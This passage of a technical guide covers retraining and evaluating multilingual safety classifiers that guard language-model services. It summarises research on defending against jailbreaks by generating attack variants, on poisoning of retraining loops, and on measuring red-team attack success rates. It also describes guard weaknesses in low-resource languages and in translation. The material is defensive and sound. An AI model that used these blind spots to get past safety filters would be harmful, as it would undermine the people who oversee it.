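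The method that takes the least compute retrains only the output layer. A separate, fixed model turns each text into an embedding $e$, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The simplest output layer turns the embedding into a score, $\sigma(w \cdot e + b)$, and the team refits only $w$ and $b$. Refitting them can't add a distinction that the embeddings lack. If the embedding model represents an Argentine insult with *trola* in nearly the same way as a Spanish complaint about a lie, no output layer will separate them reliably.

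*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes training a separate expert model for each new threat and leaving the existing experts frozen. Only the router, which assigns each message to an expert, needs an update. Freezing the experts preserves what they have learned, but the updated router could still send them the wrong messages. An operator could train one of these experts for Spanish. Routing would be easy for messages entirely in Spanish and harder for those that mix in English.

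### Rapid Response: one attack, a thousand variants

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a guard can learn from very few failures. The models in its experiments are now old, but Anthropic has adopted the method in its production safeguards, according to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

Peng and colleagues used six kinds of jailbreak (a request worded to get past a model's safeguards). The method has three steps:

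1. A language model reads an observed attack, summarises its strategy and writes variants that seek different harmful content. The researchers requested 1,000 variants for each kind of attack.
2. The team trains a LoRA adapter for the guard, here Llama Guard 2, on the 5,000 to 6,000 resulting attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
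3. The team resets the guard's threshold so that the system refuses about as many prompts as before.

Without the last step, a guard could stop more attacks just by flagging more of everything.

After the guard had seen one example of each kind of attack, the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell by 99.6%. The success rate of altered versions it hadn't seen fell by 93.6%. If half of the attacks in each group had succeeded before, 0.2% of the first group and 3.2% of the second would still succeed.

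Much of the improvement came from the variants. When the researchers trained the guard on repeated copies of the observed attacks, an average of 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they trained it on the full set of variants. The choice of the model that wrote the variants mattered less, although the strongest model led to about 40% fewer successful attacks than the weakest.

Peng and colleagues also tried a simple output layer on fixed embeddings. It lost more of its effectiveness on altered attacks than the fine-tuned guard did. Another version required no training and put the five most similar known attacks into the guard's input. It lost less effectiveness on altered attacks than the embedding method, but more than the fine-tuned guard.

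The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but the test prompts and the harmless training prompts both came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that the guard may have partly adapted to that collection. Some variants were also mislabeled. For example, a question about how to build a community warning device from household materials would have entered the training data as an attack.

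None of the tests changed only the language. A few altered attacks included translated words, but always along with other changes such as misspellings. It therefore isn't known whether a guard that learned from an English failure would catch the same failure in Spanish.

With this approach, the team also has to accept that the first few failures will get through, because it must see an attack before it can respond. That is reasonable for insults, where one miss does limited damage, but much less reasonable for help with a weapon. If nobody monitors a language, the team may never respond to attacks in it.

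Huang and colleagues showed that attackers can contaminate a retraining loop with planted material, so a team should vet the sources of new examples before training on them.

### AdaptiveGuard: an update after every unfamiliar prompt

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a guard that updates itself one prompt at a time. They trained GPT-2, a very small language model by current standards, on about 19,000 short prompts labelled safe or unsafe. The system measures how far each new prompt's internal representation is from the average representations of the safe and unsafe training prompts. If the prompt is farther than 99% of the training data, the system treats it as unfamiliar and updates a LoRA adapter.

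In a test on ten kinds of attack, the system identified 95.5% of the attacks as unfamiliar. The guard then needed a median of two updates to reach its best recall on a new kind of attack, while Llama Guard 3 needed a median of four with the same update method. Each update took 0.6 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2 seconds and 27.1 gigabytes for the 8B version of Llama Guard 3.

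To check for forgetting, Yang and colleagues tested the updated guards on 954 ordinary prompts like those in the original training data. AdaptiveGuard's F1 was about 85% and changed by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. The best version of Llama Guard scored 80%. When the researchers updated all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of an adapter, its F1 was also 80%.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because 640 of the 954 prompts were harmful. A guard that flagged every prompt would get an F1 score of 80.3%.

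When every weight was updated, AdaptiveGuard caught every attack, and its F1 was between 80.0% and 80.1% for all ten kinds of attack. A guard that had begun to flag almost everything would be expected to score like this. The likely cause is that the updates contained only attacks and no harmless prompts. The adapter reduced the problem somewhat, but its F1 of 85% is only about 5 points higher than a guard would get by flagging everything. Yang and colleagues don't report false positive rates after the updates.

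One of the ten attack sets consisted of harmful prompts in Zulu, and it was among the slowest for the guard to learn. In a run that stopped each round of training early, the guard caught 92% of the Zulu prompts, compared with an average of 98% over all ten sets.

But neither the updates nor the attack tests included any harmless Zulu, so a guard that learned to flag all Zulu would have scored 100%, much like Astroware's early classifier in Chinese. In use, a Zulu speaker's harmless question would probably look as unfamiliar to the guard as an attack. Someone who reads Zulu should therefore label such prompts before the system trains on them.

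### A guard that changes within a day

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful update loop at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Sangfor has used this loop since April 2026 as the main way to update a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters.

Staff confirm each new failure and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 texts based on these examples, half harmful and half harmless, and other checks remove flawed ones. Before training, the current classifier labels the batch. The system then shifts the batch towards the missed texts if the classifier mostly misses the new harm, or towards harmless texts if it mostly raises false alarms. Training starts from the current classifier and includes data retained from earlier rounds, which protects against forgetting.

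Handling a new threat now takes 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months the loop handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers having to take over, and the guard's general scores held up over six rounds. Much of the extra safety compared with AdaptiveGuard probably comes from the harmless half of each batch.

Ming and colleagues criticise AdaptiveGuard because a new kind of harm can look like ordinary traffic and never trigger an update. To find such harms, their own system looks for groups of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data. It measures this distance with BGE-M3, the model Astroware used to detect refusals.

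That is a good way to find new subjects, but it probably does poorly at finding languages in which the guard is weak. BGE-M3 matches meanings across languages, so a familiar kind of threat in Spanish might not stand out even if the guard always missed it. The loop covers only Chinese and English, and no one has tested whether it can add another language. An operator would still need Spanish-speaking testers to find the failures that start each round.

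### Translating first

All of these updates need examples in the weak language. An operator that has none can translate each message into English and run an English classifier on the result. The operator then has only one classifier to retrain for all languages.

*Translate, then Detect* found that translating text before classifying it beat an off-the-shelf classifier in 13 of 16 languages. The table shows some of the results, measured by how often each method scored a toxic text above a harmless one.

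| Language | Translated into English | Off-the-shelf classifier | Classifier with matching training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Turkish | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Ukrainian | 0.85 | 0.64 | Not available |
| Arabic | 0.89 | 0.92 | Not available |
| Telugu | 0.49 | 0.43 | Not available |
| Tamil | 0.44 | 0.42 | Not available |
| Amharic | 0.99 | Not available | 0.88 |

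For Spanish, translation scores within a point of a classifier trained on matching data, so it would make a good stopgap while a team collects labels.

However, the count of 13 overstates translation's advantage. In Telugu, Tamil, Kannada and Malayalam, translation won with scores below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, and excluding these languages leaves nine wins. Their texts came from the same dataset as the Hindi texts, which also scored below 0.5, possibly because the dataset labels toxicity differently from the classifiers. The researchers also picked the best combination of translator and classifier for each language after seeing the results, which favours translation because it had more combinations. With one fixed classifier, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages.

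The Amharic score is surprisingly high for a language with so little text. It would be unwise to rely on it without another test.

Translation can also remove the evidence that a message is unsafe before the classifier sees it. If a translator turns the slur *trola* into "lie", retraining the classifier in English won't help, because the slur is no longer in the text. Translation also adds delay and cost to every message.

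### Training on other languages

Another option is to train a multilingual classifier on languages that have data and hope it also works on those that don't. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) did this for 100 languages with training data in only 13.

They began with XLM-R, a small multilingual model, and translated a set of prompts into all 100 languages. They averaged XLM-R's representations of the prompts in each language, then grouped the languages into eight clusters by how close these averages were. They chose one or two languages with plenty of text from each cluster, including Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. They then translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the chosen languages and trained every weight of the model.

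The larger version of CREST, with about 560 million parameters, averaged 85.6 in Spanish over six tests. The table gives its F1 scores, out of 100, in English and in five languages that weren't in its safety training. JBB-Behaviors, one of the six tests, consists of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes.

| Language | Average over six tests | JBB-Behaviors |
| --- | --- | --- |
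| English | 86.3 | 78.1 |
| Galician | 86.1 | 77.9 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 68.6 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 71.5 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 74.4 |

CREST's average scores barely drop in new languages, but false alarms can't lower the scores on at least two of the six tests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, because they contain only harmful requests. A guard that flagged everything would score 66.7 on JBB-Behaviors, and CREST scores only 2 points higher in Thai and 5 in Hausa.

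The tests in other languages were machine-translated, like the training data. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of natural text about local cultures, the larger version of CREST scored 57 and a version of PolyGuard scored 76. Bansal and Mishra themselves cite this result as a sign of the gap between translated and natural text.

Training on languages related to the target languages seems to help, though sometimes only slightly. A version trained only on Hindi averaged 86.3 on Indic languages, compared with 82.7 for one trained only on Chinese. On East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese version led by less than a point. Training on Hindi and Chinese together beat training on either alone in both groups, so using a variety of languages may matter as much as using related ones.

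If translation is the only source of examples in a language with few labels, translating training data into that language may gain very little. On tests in Sindhi, which has far less digital text than Hindi, a classifier trained on Hindi scored 86.1 and one trained on machine-translated Sindhi scored 85.6. For Assamese, the corresponding scores were 83.9 and 84.7.

### A small local classifier

LionGuard 2 takes the output-layer approach. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built it for Singapore's government, which uses it to check text in internal services. An OpenAI embedding model turns each text into 3,072 numbers, and a network with 0.85 million parameters turns those into scores for six categories of harm and one overall score.

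Training the classifier took 60 seconds on an ordinary processor in a pilot test, while training a LoRA adapter for Llama Guard 3 took 16 hours on a powerful GPU. On the team's own test set, the classifier had an F1 score of 82.9 and the adapter 82.1. On the Singlish part of RabakBench, the adapter scored higher, at 89.8 to the classifier's 85.8. For most teams, being able to update the classifier in a minute is probably worth a score 4 points lower.

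The final training set has about 26,000 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums. Training on the local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, far above the 45.3 from public English safety datasets alone and close to the 81.5 from both together.

None of the training texts are entirely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil, although Singlish borrows words from other languages. Even so, LionGuard 2 scored 88 and 78 on RabakBench's Malay and Chinese (the paper's tables disagree about which score belongs to which). Tamil was weaker, and adding translations made it much worse:

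| Training data | F1 in Tamil |
| --- | --- |
| 85% local Singlish text, 15% English | 66.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 |
| Singlish plus machine-translated Malay and Tamil | 23.1 |
| Machine-translated Tamil only | 21.2 |

GPT-4o mini translated both RabakBench's Tamil texts and the training texts, so the training texts should have had an advantage. Their poor results suggest that the translation errors were severe. Tan and colleagues think the translations lost the toxicity of the originals or misinterpreted their context.

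Part of LionGuard 2's lead over other guards on RabakBench comes from its training data, which was labelled by the same three language models as the benchmark's original texts. The classifier could therefore have learned their labelling patterns. Its Tamil score was still 7 points below that of Google's commercial filter.

Performance depends heavily on the embedding model. With the same classifier on top, F1 on Singlish fell from 88 to 64 with the next-best embedding model. The operator also depends on the model's provider, and will have to retrain and retest the output layer if OpenAI changes or withdraws the model.

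### Giving the model a policy to read

If a guard model reads its policy along with each message, an operator can update it by editing the policy instead of retraining the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, works this way. An operator who learns about *trola* could add a sentence explaining its meanings in Argentina and Spain. The change would take effect immediately, though someone would still need to check that the model follows it.

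OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for 14 languages on general-knowledge questions in a chat setting. At the highest reasoning effort, the larger version of the model answered 85% correctly in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. These scores indicate how well the model understands each language, but OpenAI notes that they don't directly measure how well it classifies content under a policy.

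Other researchers have tested that more directly. On translated harmful prompts, Lin and colleagues found that the 20B version lost 3 points of F1 between English and Spanish. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested policies and dialogues in ten African languages and found much larger losses:

| Guard | Policy and dialogue in English | The two settings with African-language text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97 | 85 and 78 |
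| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95 | 81 and 52 |
| gpt-oss, 20B, without the safety training | 98 | 81 and 75 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 58 | 61 and 61 |

PolyGuard applies fixed categories, so it did badly even in English. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard beat it in every setting. The larger version did worse than the smaller one and in one setting fell below PolyGuard, so it isn't necessarily the safer choice for a language the model handles poorly. The extra training that turned gpt-oss into a guard added only about 3 points for the 20B model in the African-language settings, so most of the ability apparently comes from the base model.

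Running a model like gpt-oss-safeguard on every message is slow and expensive. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its internal version should check, and sometimes shows the user the reply before that check finishes. It also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

*LiSA* (2026) proposes something similar for teams that get only occasional reports from users. It leaves the guard's weights fixed and organises those reports into reusable guidance. That would suit a language with only a handful of known failures, too few to train on.

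### Choosing for Spanish and for Hausa

The best option depends mainly on how many labeled examples the team has, how good the translation is, and how long a message can wait for a decision. Every option needs some labeled examples in the target language for testing.

| Method | Training labels in the language | Translation quality needed | Delay added to each message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining or an adapter | Hundreds to thousands | High for translated examples, irrelevant for native ones | None |
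| Translating first | None | High | One translation |
| Training on other languages | None | High for the training languages only | None |
| Local classifier on embeddings | About 26,000 local texts for LionGuard 2, few in its weaker languages | None for native text | One embedding |
| Policy at run time | None | None if the model reads the language well | Usually the longest |

Spanish annotators are easy to find, and translation is reliable for plain Spanish. An operator with a few thousand labeled examples should probably train an adapter on them, together with older data and harmless messages from the same countries. Until it has those labels, it could translate borderline messages or send them to a guard model with an updated policy. Both add delay, so they are easier to use on public posts than in live conversations. Translation is the weakest choice for regional slang, where a clear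 policy or a few hundred native examples would probably help more.

Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa but relatively little digital text. Translation is harder to trust for Hausa because Astroware turned off its automatic check of Hausa translations. If the filter has to respond immediately, a guard like CREST is a reasonable start, though its score on JBB-Behaviors suggests that it may flag too much. Automatic blocking would be risky until a Hausa speaker has checked the false alarms. If messages can wait, the operator could compare the verdict on a translated version with that of a guard that reads the original, and send disagreements to a reviewer.

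The Hausa budget is probably best spent first on about 500 messages originally written in Hausa, half of them harmless. That is too few for a good classifier but enough to rule out a method that flags nearly everything. With a few thousand more, the team could train an output layer on each of several embedding models in an afternoon. If adding labels then stops improving the results, the embeddings may not represent Hausa well enough, and the money would be better spent on a stronger base model than on more labels.

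## Testing the retrained classifier before release

A retrained classifier nearly always does better on the examples it was just trained on, so a team also needs to test it on text that wasn't in the training data, including harmless text and text in other languages.

### Five tests

A sensible order is to check whether the update fixed the problem and then whether it broke anything else.

1. The original findings. If the new version still misses them, the training failed, the threshold is too high, or the live system sends the classifier different text from the text in the training set. Catching them all proves little.
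2. Unseen variants of the findings. A classifier that catches the originals but misses these has memorised their wording. The best variants come from findings that the team kept out of training entirely, so that no related text is in the training set.
3. Fresh findings from testers who didn't supply the training data. Misses here suggest that the classifier learned the original testers' favourite subjects or their regional Spanish.
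4. Harmless text in the same language. New false alarms suggest that the classifier now treats Spanish itself, or certain words, as evidence of harm.
5. Earlier tests in every other language. Worse results can come from forgetting, or from a shift in scores that makes the old threshold wrong.

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing on newly found unsafe outputs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public prompts and 33.8% on 145 new prompts.

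The new testers should also attack the old version. Finding no misses in the new version is reassuring only if the same people, given the same time, can find misses in the old one. Kaur (2026) recommends this kind of check, called a positive control, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur also warns against counting every message as a separate trial, because a tester who sends 100 messages and adjusts each one in light of the last has run only one trial.

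The classifier should be tested on two separate samples of harmless Spanish text. A random sample of ordinary messages shows how many false alarms the operator will face. A sample of look-alikes, which are harmless messages that resemble harmful ones, shows whether the classifier can tell the two apart. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has test cases in Spanish and nine other languages, and Sabadin and colleagues took their Spanish look-alikes from it. Averaging the results from the two samples would be misleading, because even a good classifier may flag 30% of look-alikes, a rate no service could tolerate on ordinary messages.

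In the older tests, the team should compare individual decisions as well as totals. A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. For $N$ items $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) defines the rate of such flips as

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{i : f_{\text{old}}(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f_{\text{new}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}\big|$$

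Suppose the old version catches 120 of 200 harmful messages and the new one catches 160. The new version may catch 50 that the old one missed but miss 10 that the old one caught, a negative flip rate of 5%. If most of those 10 are threats of violence, the team should probably fix that before release. Training on old and new data together doesn't prevent new misses like these, according to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023). A fixed list for each language of messages that every version must catch would expose the worst of them.

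### Half the misses, twice the false alarms

The Spanish service in the earlier example receives 1,000,000 messages a day, 2,000 of them harmful. Suppose retraining raises recall from 60% to 80% and the false positive rate from 1% to 2%. The classifier would then miss 400 harmful messages a day instead of 800, but it would wrongly flag 19,960 harmless ones instead of 9,980. Precision would fall from about 11% to about 7%.

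Each additional catch comes with about 25 additional false alarms (9,980 / 400), so the change is worth making only if a miss does at least 25 times as much damage as a false alarm. That is plausible for threats of violence if flagged messages only go to a reviewer, but hard to defend for mild insults if the service blocks everything it flags. If reviewers spend 30 seconds on each message, their daily workload also grows from 93 hours to 180.

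The operator can avoid the extra false alarms by raising the threshold, which gives up some of the new recall. How much depends on how the scores are distributed. For illustration, assume that the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart. Recall $R$ and the false positive rate $F$ are then linked by

$$R = \Phi\big(d + \Phi^{-1}(F)\big)$$

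where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The old classifier's rates imply a $d$ of 2.58 and the retrained one's a $d$ of 2.90.

| Version | False positive rate | Recall | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 1% | 60% | 800 | 9,980 | 10.7% |
| Old, lower threshold | 2% | 70% | 600 | 19,960 | 6.6% |
| Retrained, higher threshold | 1% | 71.5% | 570 | 9,980 | 12.5% |
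| Retrained | 2% | 80% | 400 | 19,960 | 7.4% |

Under this assumption, lowering the old classifier's threshold would have produced half of the 20-point gain without retraining. Comparing the two versions at the same false positive rate shows what retraining achieved. At a 1% rate, the retrained classifier catches about 230 more harmful messages a day without adding false alarms, which is an improvement however the operator weighs missed messages against false alarms. The operator could also set two thresholds, blocking messages above the higher one and sending those between the two to reviewers.

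### How many test items are enough

A test only estimates these rates. If the team tests each version on its own sample of $n$ items, a rough 95% interval for the difference between the rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

| Rates compared | Items per version | Difference in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall, 60% and 80% | 200 harmful | 20 | 11.2 to 28.8 |
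| False positive rate, 1% and 2% | 1,000 harmless | 1 | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| False positive rate, 1% and 2% | 5,000 harmless | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

With 200 harmful items per version, the gain in recall is clear. With 1,000 harmless items per version, the team can't distinguish a 1% false alarm rate from a 2% rate at the 95% level, because the interval for the difference includes zero. That difference amounts to nearly 10,000 false alarms a day. The team can distinguish the two rates with 5,000 harmless items per version, and about 2,300 would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

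Testing the old and new versions on the same items takes fewer items than testing each on a separate set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this item-by-item comparison. Suppose that, of 1,000 harmless messages, the old version flags 10 and the new one flags 20, with 8 messages in common. The versions disagree on 14 messages, and the new one is wrong about 12 of them. If both were equally prone to false alarms, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time.

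Variants of one finding provide less information than unrelated items. If each finding has $m$ variants and results within a family have a correlation of $\rho$, a standard correction that Kaur describes puts the effective number of items at

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If a test set has 25 variants of each of 8 findings, and variants of the same finding have a correlation of 0.1, its 200 items provide about as much information as 59 independent items. The interval for the recall gain then runs from about 4 to 36 points. Sabadin and colleagues had this problem because their tests of implicit hate used only about 20 sentence templates per language.

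The classifier can also pass a test despite having a rare fault. If it catches all 300 independent harmful messages in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. Kaur calculates that a test of 520 prompts would find no failures 59% of the time if the true failure rate were 0.1%.

When many languages are tested, some will look worse by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. The best and worst languages differed by an average of 9.2 points with 100 test cases per language, and by 4.6 points with 400. They estimate that it takes about 200 cases per language to detect one language with an error rate 10 points above the rest, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. These counts apply separately to harmful and harmless text.

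### When attack success rates can be compared

Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of their attacks that succeed. A team might announce that this rate fell from 40% before retraining to 10% afterwards. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together justify such a comparison. It must be meaningful to compare the underlying quantities (conceptual coherence), and the test must measure them accurately (measurement validity).

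Attack success rates that count attempts differently don't measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft examined an earlier study that reported 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. The study generated 392 responses to each request with its own method and judged the most promising one, but generated only one response with the rival method. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^K$. If $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

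A retrained classifier could easily look safer than the old one just because testers made fewer attempts against it. Suppose they make ten attempts at each goal with the old version but, short of time, only three with the new one. If every attempt has a 20% chance of success against either version, the reported share of goals achieved at least once falls from 89% to 49%, although the classifier is no better.

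Measurement validity can fail because of the judge, the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is

$$A = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

In one of the paper's examples, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on each system's outputs.

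A judge that is more accurate in English than in Spanish could create a false difference between languages in the same way. People can label a sample of outputs in each language to estimate $t$ and $f$, and the team can then solve for the true rate, $\alpha = (A-f)/(t-f)$. The correction is unreliable when $t$ and $f$ are close, because small errors in either then change the result a lot.

The test requests also have to be harmful. When Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that another study had classed as prohibited political activity, they found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Judgments about harm can also differ across languages and cultures (*What Counts as Attack Success?*, 2026), so Spanish and English testers need the same written policy.

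A single confirmed miss proves that the fault exists. The team can label the miss and add it to the next training set without knowing how common the fault is.

### Names and sarcasm in a Spanish test set

Even a test with enough items can be unreliable if its labels are poor. For *Nuanced Toxicity Detection in Spanish*, Mármol-Romero, Sepúlveda-Torres and colleagues (2026) collected 4,011 comments from 16 Spanish news sites. They set aside 968 for testing before using active learning to expand the training set, so the search for difficult training examples didn't alter the test.

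Their three annotators first rated toxicity on four levels and agreed poorly, with a kappa below 0.30. The researchers merged the top two levels and held four rounds of calibration, after which kappa reached 0.74. But the merged level puts a threat in the same class as a pejorative nickname, so an operator couldn't use it to check whether retraining had improved threat detection.

The middle level, "slightly toxic", covers sarcasm and mockery without insults. A small Spanish model had an average F1 of 0.79 at separating non-toxic comments from toxic ones, but only 0.62 at separating slightly toxic comments from toxic ones. Annotators can reasonably disagree about many of these borderline comments. Reporting results on them separately would stop a new version from looking better or worse just because its test contained more sarcasm.

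A classifier could also learn to treat a party's name as a sign of toxicity. In the training set, annotators had labelled 38% of comments about the Spanish Socialist party (PSOE) as toxic, compared with 24% of comments about none of the four main parties. When the researchers replaced the names of people and organisations with placeholders, the small model's F1 on toxic comments fell from 0.45 to 0.38, which suggests that it had been relying on names. The evidence is mixed, though, because two other models lost less than 0.01, and removing a name can also remove context that a fair reader would use. A more direct test is to swap one party's name for another's in the same harmless comment and see whether the score changes.

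The scores weren't reliable as probabilities either. Researchers measure calibration error by grouping comments by score and comparing the predicted share of toxic comments in each group with the actual share. The small model's error was 0.22 for toxic comments and 0.09 for non-toxic ones. Mármol-Romero and colleagues call the model underconfident about toxic comments. But its average predicted probability of toxicity was 16.6%, close to the actual share of 15.3%, so a team that checked only the average would have missed the problem.

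### Setting a threshold for each language

The same score can mean different things in different languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested an open toxicity classifier that typically scored harmless text resembling hate speech at 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese, and it flagged 42% of the harmless text in French and 58% in Portuguese. In both languages, it ranked hateful text above harmless text only slightly better than chance, so much of the difference in error rates came from Portuguese text scoring higher overall.

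A model can also assign a lower probability to a correct answer in one language than in another. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested classification services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, which chose from a fixed list what a user wanted a voice assistant to do. OpenAI's model correctly recognised a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. When a service classified a request correctly in both English and another language, the English version cleared a threshold of 0.9 more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average. Although these tests didn't involve moderation, a moderation threshold would likewise catch fewer harmful messages in a language where their scores are lower.

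Retraining can shift the scores too. Suppose the harmful share of the Spanish training data rises from 10% to 20%, which raises the odds of harm from 1:9 to 1:4. If the classifier's scores fully reflect that change, a text that used to score 0.50 will score 0.69. The team therefore needs to set the threshold again after every update.

To aim for a 1% false positive rate in Spanish, the team can score 5,000 random Spanish messages and rank them by score, highest first. Reviewers read from the top until they have found 50 harmless messages, which is 1% of the sample, and the team sets the threshold just below the fiftieth message's score. Reviewers would probably read fewer than 60 messages, since only about ten in the sample are harmful. The actual false positive rate would probably be between 0.7% and 1.3%. With a sample of 500, it could be from about 0.3% to 2.3%.

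*Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a similar method for detecting toxicity that a translation system adds. The method sets thresholds so that about 5% of professionally written harmless sentences are wrongly flagged, and uses a shared threshold where it has no specific one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also recommends a calibration sample in each language, because a threshold set for 95% accuracy in English didn't maintain that accuracy in other languages.

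Another common method, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw score $z$ by a constant $T$ before turning it into a probability, $\sigma(z/T)$. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) notes that this needs a validation set, which operators may not have. Temperature scaling never moves a probability across 0.5, so it changes no decisions at that threshold. If a language's scores are all too low, correcting them also requires an offset $b$ set for that language, giving $\sigma(z/T + b)$.

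Setting a separate threshold for each language can't fix a classifier that ranks safe and unsafe content poorly. Yao and colleagues chose a threshold for each language that kept errors among accepted answers at about 5%, but the services still accepted a share of English requests 17 to 19 points higher than the average for other languages. Similarly, setting the same false positive rate for moderation in every language would leave recall lower where the classifier is worse at separating safe from unsafe content. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as guards in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. On prompts, their average AUPRC, which takes every threshold into account, was about 5 to 6 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. Separate thresholds also require a rule about which one applies to messages that mix Spanish and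 English.

### Monitoring after release

Before switching over, the operator can run both versions on live Spanish messages while only the old one takes action. Reviewers learn most from the messages on which the versions disagree. If the new version flags everything the old one does, it also flags about 10,380 more messages a day, 400 of them harmful. Reviewers who read 500 of these additional messages should find about 19 harmful ones. If they find only three, the improvement in the tests hasn't carried over to real traffic.

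After release, the operator should keep drawing random samples of similar size in each language, including messages that the classifier didn't flag.

A random sample of unflagged Spanish messages will contain few misses, because only about one in 2,450 is now harmful. Reviewers can find more by sampling more heavily from messages with higher scores. Suppose the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages contain 300 of the 400 daily misses. Reviewers who read a random 2,000 of them, or one in 25, would find about 12 misses and multiply by 25 to estimate 300. They should still read some low-scoring messages, because a new kind of harm may score near zero.

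User appeals reveal false alarms only when people know that the service blocked their message and think an appeal is worthwhile. If 1% of the 19,960 daily false alarms led to an appeal, the operator would see about 200 appeals a day. An English-only appeal form would reduce that number without reducing the false alarms. Reviewers should also check blocked messages that nobody appealed. Sabadin and colleagues similarly warn platforms not to treat a lack of flags in a poorly supported language as evidence that nothing harmful happened.

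The team should decide in advance what will start the next round. These triggers are illustrations for the Spanish service:

| Signal | Trigger | What to check first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample of harmless messages | The whole 95% interval for the false positive rate is above 2% | Whether a higher threshold would be enough |
| Confirmed misses | Twenty of one kind in a month, or one in the most severe category | Whether the classifier received the text |
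| Share of messages flagged | Stays more than a quarter above or below the expected 2.2% for a week | Whether the traffic or the product has changed |
| Successful appeals | The number from one country doubles | Whether local slang is causing the flags |
| Outside events | An election, a launch in a new country or a new version of the assistant | Whether the existing tests cover the change |

The test sets also need renewing, because the unsafe outputs found in each round usually end up in the training data. Sabadin and colleagues recommend refreshing test sets on a schedule because harmful vocabulary changes quickly.
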